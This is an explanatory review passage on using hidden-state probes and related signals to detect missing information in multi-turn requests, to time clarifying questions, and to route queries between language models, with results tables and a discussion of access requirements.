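A user often gives the details of a task over several messages, and a model that answers after the first one has to guess the rest. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations, with 1,661 user turns in total. The tasks are solving school maths problems, writing short Python functions and turning data into sentences. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, and the user wants to know how much she raises. The turns reveal the facts one at a time, in random order. A turn counts as "underspecified" until the user has supplied every essential fact.

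Probes trained on single questions did not transfer well to conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models, so they often ranked incomplete conversations as more complete than complete ones. Probes at the first one or two layers still reached 0.77 to 0.85, partly because of surface features of the text. In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, the probes indicated too early that the user had given enough information, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns.

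Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.93. Most of this could come from the turn's position in the conversation, because later turns are more likely to be complete. A score based only on how far into the conversation the turn came did equally well. Among turns with the same turn number, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier given only the user's words averaged about the same.

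Kamiński and colleagues then used these probes as a gate. When the predicted probability of missing information reached 0.5, they prompted the model to ask one clarifying question. A simulated user replied with a fact from the script that had not yet come up in the conversation. The gate fired on 68 to 90 percent of the underspecified turns, with a precision of 0.74 to 0.88. A gate that fired equally often but at random had a precision of 0.54 to 0.58. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

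| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap of all user turns before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate given the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
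| Gate that fires until the script ends | 0.820 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.915 |

The probe gate clearly did better than asking questions at random times, so timing matters. Compared with no gate, it helped Granite and Gemma, harmed Qwen and made no clear difference to Ministral. The recap, which needs no access to hidden states, did better than the probe gate in all four models, though the difference was significant in only two. Kamiński and colleagues advise against deploying their gates as a safeguard.

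### Where the remaining loss arises

Better detection would not help much, because a gate given the true labels did at most 0.08 better than the probe gate. The muffin conversation shows why missed turns did so little harm. After three turns, the user had told Qwen the number of muffins and the price but had not mentioned the donation. The gate put the probability of missing information at only 0.35, and the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108. Across the four models, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the others, with a difference of at most 0.04.

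Most of the loss seems to come from how the models ask and what they do with the replies. Qwen did worse when it asked at exactly the right turns than when it never asked. In 62 to 77 percent of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer. The simulated user then replied that there were no further details.

The best gate kept firing until the user had revealed the whole script. A real system could not copy it, because this gate requires the number of facts the user has yet to reveal. The true-label gate also waits for all the essential facts, so the longer wait must help for some other reason. Perhaps models do better when they answer once at the end than when they revise an earlier reply.

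Setting the threshold by cost did not solve the problem either. Kamiński and colleagues used

threshold = (κ + λ + a − 1) / (a + λ)

where a is the model's accuracy on complete questions, κ = 0.1 is the cost of an extra exchange, and λ = 0.7 is the further cost of asking when nothing is missing. For a model with an accuracy of 0.8, the threshold is 0.40. This formula follows if a necessary question is worth 1 minus the cost of the exchange, as though the final answer were then always correct. The true-label gate shows that it often is not. With the cost-based threshold, Gemma's success fell from 0.584 to 0.407, and the other three models changed by less than 0.03.

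These conversations are synthetic, and the simulated user never misunderstands a question. Real users might give less helpful replies, which would make asking less valuable.

### Questions from one model to another

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used a probe to interrupt a model, called the student, during a maths problem. The student writes several candidate questions about its partial solution. The probe, a small network, reads the student's last-layer hidden states before and after each question and predicts how often the final answer will be correct. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest prediction to a teacher, usually the same model. The student then rewrites the step using the teacher's reply.

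In the more selective version, 51.4 percent of the solutions that triggered a question would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 21.1 percent for a method that intervened almost every time. But the selective version also used a separate model trained to score steps of mathematical reasoning. When the probe ran on a fixed schedule without that model, the share was 29.7 percent, so the probe alone may account for little of the selectivity.

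The questions barely changed overall accuracy. Averaged over the study's groups, accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on problems the student had got wrong and fell by 7.4 on those it had got right. The two sets of problems were nearly equal in size, so the net gain was 0.22 points. Some of these changes would probably have occurred without any questions, because a student that was right in all five earlier attempts at a problem can only do the same or worse in new ones.

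A teacher with the same weights as the student also has no extra facts, unlike a user who knows how many muffins Maria donated. Luo and colleagues found that a stronger teacher helped slightly when the timing was selective, but gave worse results than the student teaching itself when the schedule was fixed. All the problems in the study had answers, so it did not test questions with missing information.

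### Who has access to the signals

The signals differ in how much of the model a developer has to see:

| Signal | Access needed | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers | The text of several replies | Almost nobody, but each reply costs money |
| Output entropy | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | Customers of services that return only text or a few top probabilities |
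| Probe on hidden states | The network's internal vectors | Customers of closed models |
| Routing entropy | The scores of every router | Customers of closed models, and anyone using a model without MoE layers |

Internal signals take extra work to collect even when a model's weights are open. The programs that serve models efficiently usually return only text, and Luo and colleagues had to modify one of them, vLLM, to pass hidden states to their probe. Collecting a full set of MoE signals can also more than double generation time, as it did in the InnerExpert measurements. A company that runs a closed model could compute these scores and return them with each answer, but its customers would need a way to check the calibration on their own questions.

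Customers can also run a small open model on the same prompt. Milios and Pal (2026) call this model a scout in *Scout Before You Route*. They trained probes on the hidden states of a scout with 4 billion parameters to predict how likely each of five other options was to answer correctly and how much its answer would cost. The probes needed only the prompt and past answers from the other models, marked right or wrong. The scout took 19 to 28 milliseconds per query on one high-end processor.

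At the same accuracy, choosing a model this way cost 15 to 47 percent less than a random mix of the models on six of nine datasets, and about the same on the other three. On seven datasets, even its most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the best single model. A text-embedding model of the same size predicted costs less accurately on four of the datasets, so the scout's hidden states seem to contain more information than a standard text embedding.

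The scout model can also stop before its final layer. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) uses the hidden state at layer 21 of a Qwen model, so the later layers don't have to run and the model doesn't have to generate any text. The paper finds that simple classifiers using this hidden state can compete with more complex methods for choosing a model.

A scout can learn that the answering model usually gets a certain type of question wrong, but it cannot observe what happens inside that model, so it cannot detect that the model has failed to recall a particular fact. If the provider updates the model, the old records of right and wrong answers may no longer apply, and the customer has to collect new ones.
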